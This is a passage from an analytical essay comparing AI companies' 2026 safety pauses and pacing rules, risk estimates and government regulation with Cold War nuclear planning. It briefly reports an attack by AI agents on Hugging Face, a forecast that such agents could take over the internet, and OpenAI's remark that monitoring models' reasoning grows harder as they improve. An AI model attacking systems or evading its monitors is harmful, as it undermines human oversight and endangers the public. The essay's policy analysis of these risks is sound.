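Anthropic's latest delay fits the pattern less well. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a language model, when it learns its basic abilities from a large body of data. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted more time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how closely its behavior matches what its developers intend. Amodei wrote that the delay was not caused by an incident or by a credible concern that one had occurred.

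Anthropic made the announcement because it had decided that its safety work was not good enough for a model it had not yet built. It did not give a probability of disaster or a test result as the reason. This is unlike OpenAI's pauses. But Amodei had cited the Hugging Face attack two months earlier, and that attack probably affected the new standard.

Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety work, and was moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The company also fixed more than 18,000 weaknesses in its internal systems. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei expected them to make up for some, but by no means all, of the lost time. He promised to extend the delay if he was not satisfied with the progress on security by January.

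The Tech Trenches post questioned whether outsiders could check any of this. Nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original schedule, and the company alone decides when it is ready. Anthropic's share price also rose about 7 percent on the morning of the announcement, 11 days after the company went public. The post acknowledged that much of the rise may have come from index funds, which had to buy the stock that day.

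However, his own evidence suggests that the delay was real. Anthropic had already told investors on 26 October that it had put off pretraining for more than a month, and it listed the decision among the risks to its business. He acknowledges that a false statement in such a document could bring legal trouble. A company that only wanted to impress the public would have had little reason to warn investors first.

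Six weeks is also a substantial delay for the industry. Amodei wrote that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

### Fourteen days and a measure of intelligence

Amodei also announced a smaller restriction aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human help. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety research is exempt. He called the rule an experiment and a first small step.

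Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considered the offer extremely small. He had earlier compared Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes slowing from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour when he ought to stop. He now thought 85 would have been more accurate than 50.

The arithmetic supports Häggström on the length of the waiting period. He supposed, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would come between the start of rapid self-improvement and the dangerous level of ability. Waiting 14 days after each one would add at most 84 days. Amodei himself had written in September that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk.

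Amodei also wants a law requiring every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days. Over six generations, that would add about 12 to 18 months, within or close to the range he asked for. The true delay would be shorter if companies continued the same research with their older models while they waited. The law might therefore meet Amodei's own standard, but Anthropic's voluntary rule does not.

On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different kind of limit in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly surpasses human ability, becomes relative to people. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI thinks perplexity,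 used alongside other tests, is the most promising basis for the thresholds.

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, and a lower score is better. If the model gives each actual next word a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely words. If the probability is one in two, its perplexity is 2. When the probabilities vary, perplexity is exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ), where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave the *i*th of *N* words.

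A regulator could check a model's perplexity much more easily than a probability of extinction, if every company used the same text and divided it into words the same way. But perplexity, like a bomb's yield, measures only power, and somebody still has to decide how much is dangerous. For the first threshold, OpenAI looks mainly at whether people can monitor a model's reasoning and actions. The company says this monitoring has become harder as models have improved.

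### Did the estimates prepare the ground?

Estimates of the probability of catastrophe could have influenced the companies long before they announced any restriction. OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, seven months after Altman signed the statement on extinction. People who thought a catastrophe was impossible probably wouldn't have written rules to prevent one. On this account, warnings led companies to set thresholds, and because of those thresholds, a test result later led to limits on Astra.

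The account is plausible, but in it the warnings matter more than the numbers. The statement Altman signed contained no number. Researchers who believed AI was dangerous could have persuaded the companies to write the same rules without stating a percentage.

September 2026 is a closer test, because a number was in the news just before a major change in position. Amodei published his call to slow down within days of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and Evan Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the AI commentator Alberto says he thinks Coxon's resignation made the public more receptive to Amodei's call.

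Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. He thought AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, because it was helping to build its own successors, and the attack on Hugging Face alarmed him. Neither reason was a probability of disaster. Hubinger's estimate may have made the essay easier to publish or helped it find an audience, but there's no sign that it caused the decision.

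He did use a forecast to explain why an attack that caused so little damage mattered. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This forecast resembles a Cold War casualty estimate more than most published AI probabilities do, because it describes the result of a particular event and gives a timeframe. He presented it as his own worry, not as the output of a model, but it still helped him argue for acting before anything worse happened.

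By November, Amodei was arguing against treating the risk as a single number. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with "some fixed, random probability of disaster". He thinks the risk depends on how carefully companies train, test and monitor their models, and on whether they hold back a model when something looks wrong.

He is right that choices affect the risk, but that is a reason to improve the estimates, not abandon them. The NESC's 1963 study could help Kennedy choose because it compared striking first with waiting. An AI company could compare the risk under two policies in the same way. If its experts put the chance of disaster at 25 percent on the current schedule and 15 percent with a two-year delay (invented numbers), they would have a much stronger argument for the delay than either figure alone would give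 them. The estimates would be highly uncertain, but a company that delays a model has already made a judgment like this.

### What governments did

Governments have so far asked less of AI companies than some of the companies have asked of themselves. According to Alberto, President Trump rejected Amodei's call to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and Xi Jinping said the call came from a "Cold War playbook". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. All three objected because of which country would gain from a slowdown, and none disputed that AI was dangerous.

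The two governments nonetheless agreed in late September to create a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In both cases, the rivals found it easier to agree on how to communicate in an emergency than on how to limit what they were building.

On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary and legally unenforceable agreement on internal controls and outside auditing. Amodei compares it to his own proposal for embedded evaluators, independent experts who work inside a company with nearly the same access as employees. Musk had suggested a compromise after Amodei's first essay. He thought companies were unlikely to slow their research but could keep new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's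 *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

Lotz (2026) points out in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that American states have gone further than Washington. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk partly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers have to publish how they assess such risks. These figures determine which dangers developers must consider, but they do not set a maximum acceptable probability.

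European rules come closer to requiring an estimate. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks companies that sign it to estimate both the probability and the severity of the most serious harms. Companies may answer in words such as "moderate" instead of numbers. This is reasonable when the evidence is poor, but it makes it harder for an outsider to say later that a company was wrong.

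Written requirements can also produce documents that have little effect on a company's decisions. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the same blogger, thezvi, complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and kept a separate one for its own use. He praises Anthropic's and OpenAI's risk reports for revealing embarrassing information, but doubts that a law could make an unwilling company write an equally honest report.

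Amodei now wants federal law to do more. It would require companies to assess the risks before each new training run as well as before release, and let a regulator block a model that was too dangerous. States could still pass stricter laws. Lotz reports that calls for new restrictions were growing in Washington as the balance of power there was about to shift. If Congress acts, it will probably be more because of the summer's incidents than because of any survey, since the extinction figures had already been public for years.

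### Which Cold War explanations recur?

Rivalry is the clearest parallel with nuclear planning, and the AI companies admit it. Anthropic's new policy in February and its warning in June both depended on what competitors would do. OpenAI has written that its September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. Amodei calls a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

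But AI companies have sometimes held back despite their rivalry. OpenAI paused its training twice without anyone else promising to do the same, and Anthropic moved first on internet access. When Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, Altman promised that OpenAI would too.

Amodei thinks competition can also spread good practices, which he calls a "race to the top". He tells people who join Anthropic to let the companies they turned down know which safety practice persuaded them, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. Nuclear planning had no close parallel, because Soviet officers could not leave to join SAC. thezvi objects that a company leading the race to the top also encourages others to race toward more powerful AI.

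The NESC used relative scoring to find a winner in a nuclear war. Amodei uses a different form of it when he justifies Anthropic's existence partly by arguing that the overall risk from AI can be lower with the company than without it. If the chance of catastrophe were 30 percent without Anthropic and 25 percent with it, the company could count the difference as a success even though the remaining risk would be enormous. By that comparison alone, the company could justify continuing at any level of risk, as long as the risk would be higher without it.

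Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He has not explained how the company would find that out, as thezvi objects, and he gives no numerical threshold for "safely". The promise would be much more useful if it named the test results or the estimated risk that would make Anthropic stop.

As with the nuclear estimates, control over the people who make the estimates is also a problem. AI companies design many of the tests, run them on their own models and decide how to respond to the results. Their staff can therefore act on a bad result much faster than the NESC could, because it had no power over the war plan. But the companies' managers also have the strongest reasons to doubt a bad result.

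Outside evaluators could reduce this conflict, and they have already found problems that OpenAI had not fixed. But the promised access seems to have been hard to deliver. According to thezvi, the companies have given evaluators access, but not to everything an employee could see, partly to protect trade secrets. Civilian officials at the Pentagon had a similar difficulty with the planners in Omaha.
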